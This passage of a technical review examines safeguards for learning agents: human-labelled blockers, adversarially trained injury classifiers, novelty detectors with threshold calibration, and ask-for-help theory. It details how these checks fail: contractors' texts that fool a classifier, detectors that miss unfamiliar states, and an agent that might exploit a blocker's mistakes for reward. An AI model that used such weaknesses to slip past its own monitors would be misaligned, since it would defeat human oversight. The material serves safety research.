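No single value of $\lambda$ worked best. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and later started in the opposite corner, next to a trap. With $\lambda$ at zero, the system could request labels for places the agent had never visited. It learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real behaviour in the first corner failed 75% of the time. But in a car-racing game, the best results came from allowing only sequences that were possible under the learned model. Reddy and colleagues had designed the navigation task to favour unrealistic queries,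 and a program supplied all the labels, whereas a person might be unable to judge an implausible image of a car.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena by keyboard so that the system could learn a model of it. Contractors spent another ten hours judging video clips generated by this model. They drew a curve for each clip that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge, instead of labelling single steps.

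Training with ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to collect all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent them and think more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

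The 170 hours cover a different task from Pong, so a direct comparison would mean little. But the labour no longer increases as the agent becomes more cautious, because the system chooses what the person sees. Most of the hours went into exploration, and a blocker for a second task in the same arena could reuse the model.

When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and trained the system again, the agent was about as safe as before. The model then had no examples of falls and could hardly have generated a realistic one, but it didn't need to, because the contractors gave negative scores to positions near the edge. The method therefore depends on there being visible signs before the danger occurs. Rahtz and colleagues describe a case without such signs, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and nothing looks wrong until the gripper opens. They suggest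 that the robot could first practise with plastic cups, in the hope that the model would generalise. People also have to recognise the danger, which may not be possible if a future system finds subtle ways to tamper with its own reward.

### Examples written to fool the classifier

People can also write the dangerous cases themselves. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this with a text filter in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. The classifier acts as a blocker, with injury treated as the catastrophe.

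After training a first classifier, the researchers paid contractors to write passages describing injuries that it would accept. They used another language model to paraphrase the successful examples, then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. In one example that fooled the first classifier, a character says he is fine, and his friend looks at his hand and replies that it is his only one. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of the three rounds.

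They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these injuries. That is a miss rate of 0.08%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.26%. So even 100,000 snippets, each with at least two human labels, were too few to establish a miss rate below 0.1% or to show whether the adversarial examples had helped.

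The time contractors needed to fool the classifier was more informative. It rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 for the last with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it, so the last classifier was harder to fool. These times measure resistance to particular attackers with particular tools, and converting them into a miss rate would require knowing how often cases that fool the classifier occur naturally.

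The written examples differed from natural injuries. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. Members of the research team used other strategies and found more blatant injuries that the classifiers also missed, so the contractors' examples did not cover every weakness. An agent that gains reward from the blocker's mistakes might find other weaknesses that no person would think of.

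The low miss rate also relied on a very strict threshold, at which the classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This barely affected the quality of the stories because the language model could propose another sentence, but there is no time to generate and check alternatives in this way when driving a car in traffic.

### Simulation and extrapolation

A conventional simulator can label a collision at once because the program knows where every object is. This brings $t$ close to zero, though catastrophes may be as rare as ever. To check their estimates, Uesato and colleagues ran the body controller for 20 million episodes. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, that yields about 180 falls, none of which a person had to watch.

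This works only if someone can write a rule that defines the catastrophe, such as one based on the height of the body's head. Otherwise, a person would still have to label the simulated scenes. The simulator also contains only the hazards its designers thought of, so it has the same unknown share $u$ of missing cases. A miss in a realistic simulation is a reason to fix the blocker, but a lack of misses is limited evidence that the blocker is good, because the designers may have left out the cases it would miss.

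A developer can try to extrapolate from near-failures instead of producing actual failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for language models, where testing billions of queries would be impractical. For each query in a small set, the method estimates the probability that the model will respond in an unwanted way. It then fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities and extends it to the number of queries expected in real use.

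A blocker's scores could serve a similar purpose. Suppose two blockers each catch all 120 test cases with a threshold of 0.1, but the lowest score given to a catastrophic action is 0.8 for the first blocker and 0.11 for the second. The second is much more likely to miss one soon, although the rule of three gives the same bound for both. This extrapolation assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. The forecasting study makes the same assumption about its queries, and suggests updating the forecast during real use as a partial remedy. A forecast for a blocker would fail if the agent moved somewhere like the corner in Road Runner, where catastrophic actions could score low without any warning in the earlier scores.

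## What makes a situation novel, and how it is detected

A system that queries the supervisor only in novel situations needs a novelty detector, a procedure that scores how unfamiliar a situation is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors measure how strange an observation looks, or how badly a model predicts what happens next. For safety, a detector needs to recognise when the supervisor's past labels are not enough to determine whether an action is safe, which can happen even when nothing looks strange.

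### A definition

Suppose a set $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the rules that might separate catastrophic actions from harmless ones. The supervisor's labels $D$ rule out some of them, and $\mathcal{H}_D$ contains those that fit every label so far. A state $s$ and action $a$ are novel if at least two of the remaining rules disagree about them:

$$\exists\, h, h' \in \mathcal{H}_D : \quad h(s,a) \neq h'(s,a).$$

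In the Pong experiment, the supervisors never let the paddle come closer than 20 to the forbidden zone. One rule that fits their labels blocks every downward move within 23 of the zone. Another blocks downward moves only between 20 and 23. The two rules give different results for a downward move at a distance of 10, so that move is novel. An engineer who had excluded the second rule as absurd would not count the move as novel.

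Novelty therefore depends on $\mathcal{H}$, the set of rules the engineer considers plausible. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every conceivable rule, everything without a label is novel, and if it contains only one rule, nothing is. Every detector relies on an assumption about which rules are plausible, for example that similar situations have the same label.

Which situations a detector flags as novel also depends on whether it learns from labelled situations or from everything the agent has seen. If an agent spends a million frames in one corner while nobody watches, it gains no labels there, but a detector that keeps learning from the agent's experience will eventually classify the corner as familiar.

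### Four things that go by the name of novelty

**Unfamiliar observations** are inputs that differ from those in training, though the correct answers stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of an agent that trained by day and then works at night.

When the **dynamics change**, the observations look familiar but actions have different results. For example, a car with worn tyres takes longer to stop, even though its observations of the road are the same.

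A situation can be novel because the blocker has seen only a few examples of it, so its estimate could easily be wrong. More examples of the same kind would reduce this uncertainty, which is why statisticians treat it separately from randomness that more data can't reduce, such as the roll of a die.

Labels are ambiguous when two rules explain all of them equally well, and more examples of the same kind would not help to choose between the rules. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the task of noticing such cases "inductive ambiguity identification" and illustrates it with a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network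 learned to recognise brightness instead. One labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would have resolved the ambiguity.

None of the four is the same as danger, because each can be present when nothing is at risk and absent when an action is fatal.

| Kind | Present but harmless | Absent but deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observation | A town has repainted its kerbs | A pedestrian steps out on the car's usual route |
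| Changed dynamics | New tyres shorten the braking distance | The car drives off a cliff and falls as expected |
| Too little data | The car has rarely used an empty car park | The car heads for a wall, as in thousands of earlier examples |
| Ambiguous labels | Nobody has labelled plastic bags, and one blows across the road | Every plausible rule forbids hitting a cyclist |

The harmless cases take up the supervisor's time. The deadly ones in the table should not need an alarm, because the labels cover them and the blocker should stop them. The remaining problem is a familiar danger that the blocker gets wrong. Hodge and colleagues describe three road signs that a European car might misread. The first is a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions the car was built for. The second is a rare European sign that appears in very few training images. A detector might flag both. The third sign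 is common in the training data, but the model failed to learn it because of how the engineers tuned its training. A detector that scores unfamiliarity would not flag this sign, because it looks familiar.

### Asking when the remaining rules disagree

The definition above suggests keeping every rule that fits the labels and asking for feedback whenever those rules disagree. The KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework does this for rules that predict probabilities. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes KWIK as a game.

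1. The game fixes a true rule $h^*$ from the set $\mathcal{H}$, which the learner does not know.
2. A new example $x$ arrives, and the learner compares the predictions of all rules that have done well so far.
3. If the predictions differ by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the learner answers. It loses the game if its answer is more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth.
4. If they differ by more, the learner declares the example ambiguous, sees a label for it, and drops the rules that no longer fit.

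A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner must avoid wrong predictions without asking for too many labels. If labels contain no mistakes or randomness and $\mathcal{H}$ contains 100 candidate yes-or-no rules, the learner needs at most 99 labels, because it asks only when the remaining rules disagree, and each label then eliminates at least one of them. Unlike most methods for choosing what to label, KWIK does not assume that future examples resemble past ones.

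This approach assumes that the true rule is in the set. If every rule in the set concerns brightness, the rules may all agree about a sunny photograph of an American tank, and the learner will answer confidently and wrongly. Taylor and colleagues also note that efficient methods exist only for simple sets, such as a small number of rules or linear rules with few variables. If a version tolerates a missing true rule, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

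Bayesian classifiers have a similar problem. They could become uncertain about the sunny American tank if they had a variable for how much light levels matter. But someone has to include that variable, and the tank researchers did not know that light levels mattered.

### Five kinds of score

A neural network can represent far too many rules to list, so practical detectors use a substitute for the definition. In the formulas below, $x$ is a list of numbers describing the situation and possibly the proposed action.

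**Distance.** The detector measures the distance from $x$ to every labelled example and keeps the smallest, $z = \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$. A cheaper version measures the distance from the average $\mu$ of the familiar data and takes account of their spread $\Sigma$. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for novelty detectors in reinforcement learning, include this Mahalanobis distance:

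$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. If speed has a standard deviation of 10 and tilt one of 1, and they vary independently, a change of 5 adds about 0.25 to the score for speed and 25 for tilt. But a gap in the middle of the familiar data scores low because it is close to the average.

**Ensemble disagreement.** The engineer trains $M$ networks on the same task, with different starting weights and different samples of the data. The score is the variance of their predictions $p_m$,

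$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is their average. This is closest to the formal definition, with a handful of trained networks in place of all the rules that fit.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. A detector can score novelty by running the same input through one network 50 times, with a new selection each time, and measuring the variance of the 50 predictions. Taylor and colleagues cite this method as progress against the overconfidence of neural networks, since dropout approximates a type of Bayesian model. It requires only one trained network, but the 50 versions share its weights and probably many of its mistakes.

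**Density and reconstruction error.** A density detector estimates $\hat p(x)$ by adding up small bumps centred on the familiar examples, and uses $-\log \hat p(x)$ as the novelty score. This score becomes unreliable when $x$ has many dimensions. An autoencoder compresses $x$ and rebuilds it, and the score is the squared difference between $x$ and the rebuilt copy. Because it is trained only on familiar inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, but a powerful autoencoder may rebuild them well.

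**Prediction error.** A learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the detector compares the prediction with what happened. The version in OOD-RL-Bench, called PEDM, uses several networks that each generate several guesses. Its score is the squared error of the best guess,

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\bigl\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \bigr\rVert^2,$$

so a transition counts as strange only if no guess came close.

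Distance and density respond to unfamiliar observations, prediction error to changed dynamics, and ensembles and dropout mainly to a lack of data. For a blocker, timing matters more than these differences. Prediction error needs $s_{t+1}$, so the detector can calculate it only after the action has taken effect, when it is too late to stop that action but still possible to warn about the next one. The other four scores can be available before the action takes effect.

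### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

In this invented example, four blockers each estimate the probability that an action is catastrophic. The system blocks the action if the average of their estimates exceeds 0.5 and queries the supervisor if the standard deviation exceeds 0.1.

| Action | Four estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.007 | Passes |
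| Unfamiliar and catastrophic | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Query |
| Unfamiliar and catastrophic | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.007 | Passes |

In the middle row, the disagreement leads to a query. In the last row, the ensemble is as confident as it is about the harmless action, and both figures are identical.

The four networks are likely to agree in this way when they all rely on the same shortcut. They learn from the same labels and usually have the same design, so different starting weights may not lead any of them to learn a different rule. Four networks trained on the tank photographs could all learn to sort them by brightness, and four blockers trained on the same wrong labels would learn the same mistakes. Adding more networks helps only if some of them generalise differently, which the engineer can encourage by giving them different designs or inputs.

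### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar situations that they kept out of the detector's training. Suppose they accept false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of familiar situations. They calculate the scores of $n$ such situations, sort them from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 99 situations and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If a new situation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among those 99. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This method, called conformal calibration, works with any score, however crude, provided the old and new situations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely.

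The calculation limits false alarms and places no limit on missed novelties. A detector that gave every situation a random score would satisfy it.

To limit how many catastrophic actions a blocker misses, an engineer has to calibrate its threshold on catastrophic examples. If the engineer has 120 examples that the blocker did not train on, and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them, the next catastrophic action has at most a 1 in 121 chance (0.8%) of scoring lower and being missed. That chance is an average over the sets of examples the engineer might have drawn. The rule of three gives a larger bound, 2.5%, because it allows for an unlucky set.

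Conformal prediction can also produce a set of plausible labels that contains the correct one in, say, 95% of cases. A blocker could query the supervisor whenever the set contains both "harmless" and "catastrophic". Taylor and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee insufficient when a single error could be unacceptable. The guarantee is even weaker when catastrophes are rare. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a system that always answers "harmless" is correct 99.99% of the time, so it meets the guarantee while missing every catastrophe.

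The guarantee no longer holds when the agent moves somewhere new, such as the corner in Road Runner. The new situations all come after calibration, so the possible orders of the situations are no longer equally likely. The 0.8% limit therefore applies only to dangers like those in the log, and the system needed a detector for the others. The false-alarm limit can also fail, because a learning agent keeps reaching harmless new places. The false-alarm rate may rise far above $\alpha$ until someone labels those places and recalibrates.

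### Current evidence

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag et al.) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with four possible engine commands. The detectors learned from 30 normal episodes flown by a trained agent. The tests covered nine faults, such as noisy sensors, delayed observations or a stuck engine, with 20 episodes for each. Each test episode had one fault, which began a third of the way through.

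They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scores often rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong, so they compared each faulty step with the same moment in a normal episode. One detector's AUROC was 0.90 when they compared later steps with earlier ones, but 0.54 with the correct comparison.

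No detector was best for every fault. Several recognised noisy sensors almost perfectly, but the best AUROC for delayed observations was 0.70, because an observation from a few steps ago looks normal. When a fault changed the effect of only one engine command, the best AUROC was 0.64.

In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue that simple scores are enough. For each measurement, their detector calculates the average over the last ten steps and the similarity of the latest value to the others, then checks whether this pair is unusual. Training took about two seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, which uses 794 quantities. On a pole-balancing task with noise that persisted from step to step, its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96 when the noise affected only the observations.

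The simple detector, DEEDEE, did worse than PEDM in some tests. On four of the five severe faults in a robot-arm task, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99. Aljaafari and colleagues also compared steps before and after the fault within an episode, so a rise in the scores over time could have affected their results.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more ambitious idea. A large prediction error may indicate a fault, but some normal events are also hard to predict. They reasoned that such an event might be equally hard to predict backwards, from the new state to the old one. Their detector, ACTI, therefore compares the two directions:

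$$i_t = \log q_{\mathrm f}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_{\mathrm r}(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t),$$

where $q_{\mathrm f}$ and $q_{\mathrm r}$ are the probability densities that a forward and a backward model give to the transition. The detector measures how far $i_t$ lies from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The researchers tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten independently trained agents in each. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a version with only the forward model, and with the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner. The main hypothesis therefore failed, and the researchers recommend the forward-only version.

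The improvement came from less striking parts of the design. Averaging over 20 steps instead of one added 0.040 to the AUROC, including the agent's action added 0.010, and calibrating each point in the episode separately added 0.009. Calibrating each point separately suits episodes that all begin alike, but is harder to apply to a robot that works continuously.

### How long until the alarm

AUROC does not measure whether the alarm comes in time. The table below compares accuracy and average delay in Mittag and colleagues' two studies. The last column gives the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The ensembles in these studies predict the next state instead of the supervisor's label.

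| Detector | AUROC, LunarLander | Delay in steps | AUROC, six environments | Delay in steps | False alarms at 95% detection, six environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 109 | 0.83 | 53 | 39% |
| Density | 0.73 | 163 | 0.72 | 47 | 61% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.71 | 130 | 0.86 | 31 | 33% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 132 | 0.86 | 27 | 35% |
| Recent averages and trends | 0.84 | 49 | 0.90 | 39 | 22% |
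| PEDM | 0.87 | 272 | 0.92 | 13 | 22% |
| ACTI | not tested | not tested | 0.96 | 11 | 13% |

On LunarLander, PEDM had the highest accuracy but also the longest delay. Its average delay was 272 steps, for a fault that lasted at most 334. It never raised an alarm when the fault affected a single engine command. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal steps, which makes false alarms rare but also lets most faulty steps pass. In the larger study, every detector's threshold allowed alarms on about 5% of normal steps, and PEDM's delay fell to 13 steps. The easier set of faults probably also helped.

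The shorter delays are less impressive than they look, because some of the quick alarms after a fault may have been false alarms that happened to come at the right time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a normal episode of 500 steps contains about 25 false alarms. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps to raise its first alarm after a fault, compared with 11 for ACTI. This comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to come in clusters.

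Whether 11 steps is soon enough depends on the task. The slow-braking puck that Xu and colleagues used in their look-ahead experiments needed 13 steps to stop from full speed. If a fault began less than 24 steps before the obstacle, an alarm after 11 steps would usually come too late to prevent the collision. The 11 steps are an average, so many alarms take longer.

### Road Runner's corner and a new room in Montezuma's Revenge

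In these benchmarks, the agent's policy is fixed when the faults occur, whereas the Road Runner agent moved to an unusual part of the screen because its policy had changed. The closest test to an Atari game is a simplified Breakout in the larger study, with noisy or missing observations, a shift in all the measurements, and a stuck control as the faults. The AUROC there was about 0.80 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.81 for ensemble disagreement and for PEDM, and 0.91 for ACTI. The following judgements about Road Runner and Montezuma's Revenge are therefore inferences from how each score works.

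| Score | Bird in the top right corner of Road Runner | New room in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between images | Probably no alarm | Alarm on the first frame |
| Distance between the characters' positions | Alarm | Alarm only if the description includes the room |
| Density or reconstruction error of images | Weak signal, possibly no alarm | Alarm on the first frame |
| Ensemble disagreement or dropout | Uncertain | Likely |
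| Prediction error | Probably no alarm | Alarm after entering, then few |

Distance between images fails to detect novelty in Road Runner because the bird is small. Suppose it covers 100 of 7,000 pixels. Moving it changes at most 200 pixels, the 100 it leaves and the 100 it now covers. Once those areas no longer overlap, moving it further doesn't raise the score, so the far corner scores no higher than a place one bird's width away. Prediction error also fails, because the bird and the coyote move in the corner just as they do elsewhere. Mittag and colleagues describe this gap in their second study. As a remedy, they tested a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, but adding it to ACTI brought no improvement on the faults they studied, none of which involved an agent that wandered off by itself.

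An ensemble of blockers might have disagreed about the corner if the labels didn't determine the right decision there. But the corrected blocker's success suggests that wrong labels caused the error, and all the members might have learned the same mistake from them. In that case, the problem was the labels rather than the corner, and a novelty detector was the wrong remedy.

A score based on the bird's position would have triggered an alarm while the bird was still waiting for the coyote, early enough to save it. But it would also have triggered one at every harmless place the bird had not yet visited. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the supervisor would have had to judge 800,000 of the 16 million frames before the agent discovered the corner, which would take 178 hours at 0.8 seconds per frame.

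Montezuma's Revenge suits detectors better. A new room changes most of the screen, so if the nearest ledge is a few steps from the entrance, even a detector based on prediction error gives a warning before the agent reaches it. The detector also gives warnings in new rooms without ledges. Labelling 1,000 frames in each of 20 rooms would take the supervisor about 4.4 hours, compared with the year or more that Saunders and colleagues estimated for watching 100 million frames.

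Most of the judging time would go to rooms the agent already knew. If 5% of 100 million frames were false alarms, judging them would take 46 days. To keep false alarms to another 4.4 hours of judging, the engineer would have to set a threshold that only one familiar frame in 5,000 exceeds. A new room would probably still exceed it, because almost everything on the screen is different, but a small bird in an unusual corner probably would not.

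## What theory guarantees when an agent may ask for help

Calibrating a novelty detector limits its false alarms but not the number of catastrophes it lets through. Theorists have found rules for when an agent should ask for help that limit catastrophes and still leave the supervisor free much of the time. However, these rules rest on strong assumptions, and they guarantee almost nothing when the agent's situation takes more than a few numbers to describe.

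### Survival over a whole run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model a run of $T$ steps. At each step the agent observes its situation, a list of numbers $x_t$, and either takes an action $y_t$ or queries the supervisor, whom they call a mentor. The supervisor answers a query with the action they would take themselves. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that the step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the agent's chance of surviving the whole run, and its shortfall against a supervisor with policy $\pi^m$ is

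$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the supervisor's answers.

Most learning theory requires only that the average shortfall per step approach zero. A typical guarantee allows total losses of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, which is 1,000 in a million steps, or 0.001 per step. If each step carried a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps would be about $e^{-1000}$. For a 99% chance of avoiding it, the average risk per step must be no more than about one in 100 million.

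Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total shortfall to approach zero as $T$ grows. This is possible even though risk accumulates during a run, because the designer chooses the agent's settings for a known run length and makes the agent more cautious from the first step when the run is longer.

The weaker kind of guarantee is enough when no single error can be catastrophic. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves one for a learner that pays for expert answers and learns to correct them. The learner's total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the loss in any one round, which rules out catastrophes.

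### Borrowing answers from similar situations

An agent that learns only from queries needs some reason to apply an answer beyond the situation in which it asked. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the supervisor would take in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

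The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in $x$ with the right answer for $x$, and the second is the chance of avoiding it in $x$ with the right answer for $x'$. If $L$ is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, using the answer for $x'$ changes that chance by at most 0.02. Without an assumption like this, any departure from the supervisor's action could cause a catastrophe. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even when the supervisor's policy is fairly simple.

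The assumption suits dangers that increase gradually better than sudden ones, such as a ledge. Suppose an engineer scales a game screen 160 pixels wide to a width of 1. At one spot the supervisor safely steps right, but one pixel further on, the same step is a fatal fall. The chance of survival drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/160, so $L$ must be at least 160. The limits on the shortfall given below are proportional to $L$, so a limit of 0.01 at $L = 1$ would become 1.6 at $L = 160$, which is too large to guarantee anything.

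### Too many separate regions

Similarity alone is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case shortfall of any algorithm approaches 1. In that case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the supervisor would certainly have avoided.

The proof constructs an environment in which this happens. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides this interval into $f$ equal sections, and in each section one action is always safe. The other is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability $L/2f$. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating the similarity assumption. A query therefore provides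 information only about its own section.

Suppose $L$ is 1, the run has a million steps, the agent may make 1,000 queries, and there are 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

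The number of sections must lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask once in each section. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would survive at least 61% of the time.

The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations beforehand. But it describes a worst case in which the right answer in one region is unrelated to the right answer in the next. Real dangers usually follow rules that cover many regions, such as "do not hit pedestrians". An agent that can learn such rules can avoid the theorem's conclusion.

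### A learned policy with a distance check

For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than $c$ metres", with $c$ unknown, has VC dimension 1 because no rule in it brakes for the further of two obstacles but not for the nearer. In the impossibility proof, the answers in all $f$ sections can vary freely, so the VC dimension is $f$ and grows without limit.

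The algorithm for two actions works as follows.

1. The agent keeps a weight for every policy on a finite list that approximates the class. At each step, it makes a random query with a fixed probability.
2. After a random query, it lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with the supervisor's answer.
3. If it makes no random query, it picks a policy from the list, with probability in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action which that policy proposes.
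4. It then finds the nearest stored situation in which the supervisor took the same action. If this is further away than a set threshold, it queries the supervisor and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, meaning steps on which the agent's action differs from the supervisor's. The distance check limits the extra risk from each mistake to $L$ times the threshold, under the similarity assumption. With the weights alone, the agent would make few mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. The check compares only situations with the same action because a nearby situation in which the supervisor braked is no evidence that accelerating is safe.

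The random queries can correct a policy that is confidently wrong, although many of them fall in familiar situations. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) tested a greedy rule that passed a language model's maths problems to experts only where it estimated the model's accuracy to be too low. If early luck inflated that estimate, the rule stopped passing problems on and never received the feedback that would have corrected it. Across 100 runs in one setting, the share of problems passed on ranged from 15% to 31%, and the accumulated loss ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that passed on the smallest share tended to lose most. A rule that used a deliberately pessimistic estimate did not have this problem.

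The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues, unlike that of a calibrated threshold, also allows new situations to depend on what the agent did earlier. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the situations must not be too concentrated, meaning that the chance of landing in any region can be at most $1/\sigma$ times that region's share of the whole space, for some constant $\sigma$. An agent that settles in one corner of the screen, as in Road Runner, would make $\sigma$ very small and the guarantee very weak. Classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, do not need this restriction, but even the braking rule does not meet this condition.

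### What the rates mean for a million steps

Let $n$ be the number of dimensions, that is, how many numbers describe a situation. With the best choice of settings, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the shortfall and the number of queries are about

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} .$$

The table applies these formulas to a run of a million steps. The shortfall is the number of mistakes times the cost of each.

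| Dimensions | Mistakes | Cost of each mistake | Shortfall | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 970,000 |

In one dimension, the supervisor answers requests for help on a tenth of the steps, and the agent survives almost as often as the supervisor would. In ten dimensions, the supervisor answers on 72% of the steps, yet even with a perfect supervisor, the guarantee allows the agent to survive only half the time. Reducing the gap between their survival rates to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take a run of $10^{42}$ steps.

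The cause is the number of examples needed to cover the space. Placing a labelled example within about 0.1 of every situation takes around ten examples in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions. The agent cannot ask for that many, so it has to accept answers from distant situations, and each mistake causes a large loss.

At the 0.8 seconds per judgement that Pong required, 100,000 queries take 22 hours and 720,000 take 160 hours, compared with 222 hours for watching every step. The supervisor would also have to stay available for the whole run, because the agent makes random queries at the same rate throughout and only the queries from the distance check become rarer. When Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as becoming self-sufficient, they mean that the share of steps with a query is smaller in longer runs.

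The guarantee is useless for an image of 7,000 pixels if every pixel counts as a dimension. The agent would query the supervisor on all but about 500 of the million steps, and the shortfall could still be 0.999. The theory allows a shorter description, such as the few dozen numbers that a trained network might extract from an image, as long as the description satisfies the similarity assumption and the agent can measure distances in it. These conditions are demanding for text, because a usable description has to place "Give the patient the injection" far from "do not give the patient the injection", even though the two share nearly all their words.

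These figures are upper limits for the worst case, and an agent whose situations vary in only a few ways could do much better. But the dropped constants can be large. One of them is the greatest distance between two situations, raised to the power $n$. If that distance is 2, the constant is about 1,000 in ten dimensions.

### Agents that also seek reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning any reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that should also earn reward, in environments that never reset and where some actions have permanent effects. In one example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which by itself, but it can find out with a single query.

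Their measure of success compares the agent's total reward with the total the supervisor would earn from the same starting state. If the agent ruins its prospects on the first step, the measure therefore counts the reward it loses on every later step. Many older guarantees compare the two from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent in a hopeless state counts as successful if it does as well as anyone could from there.

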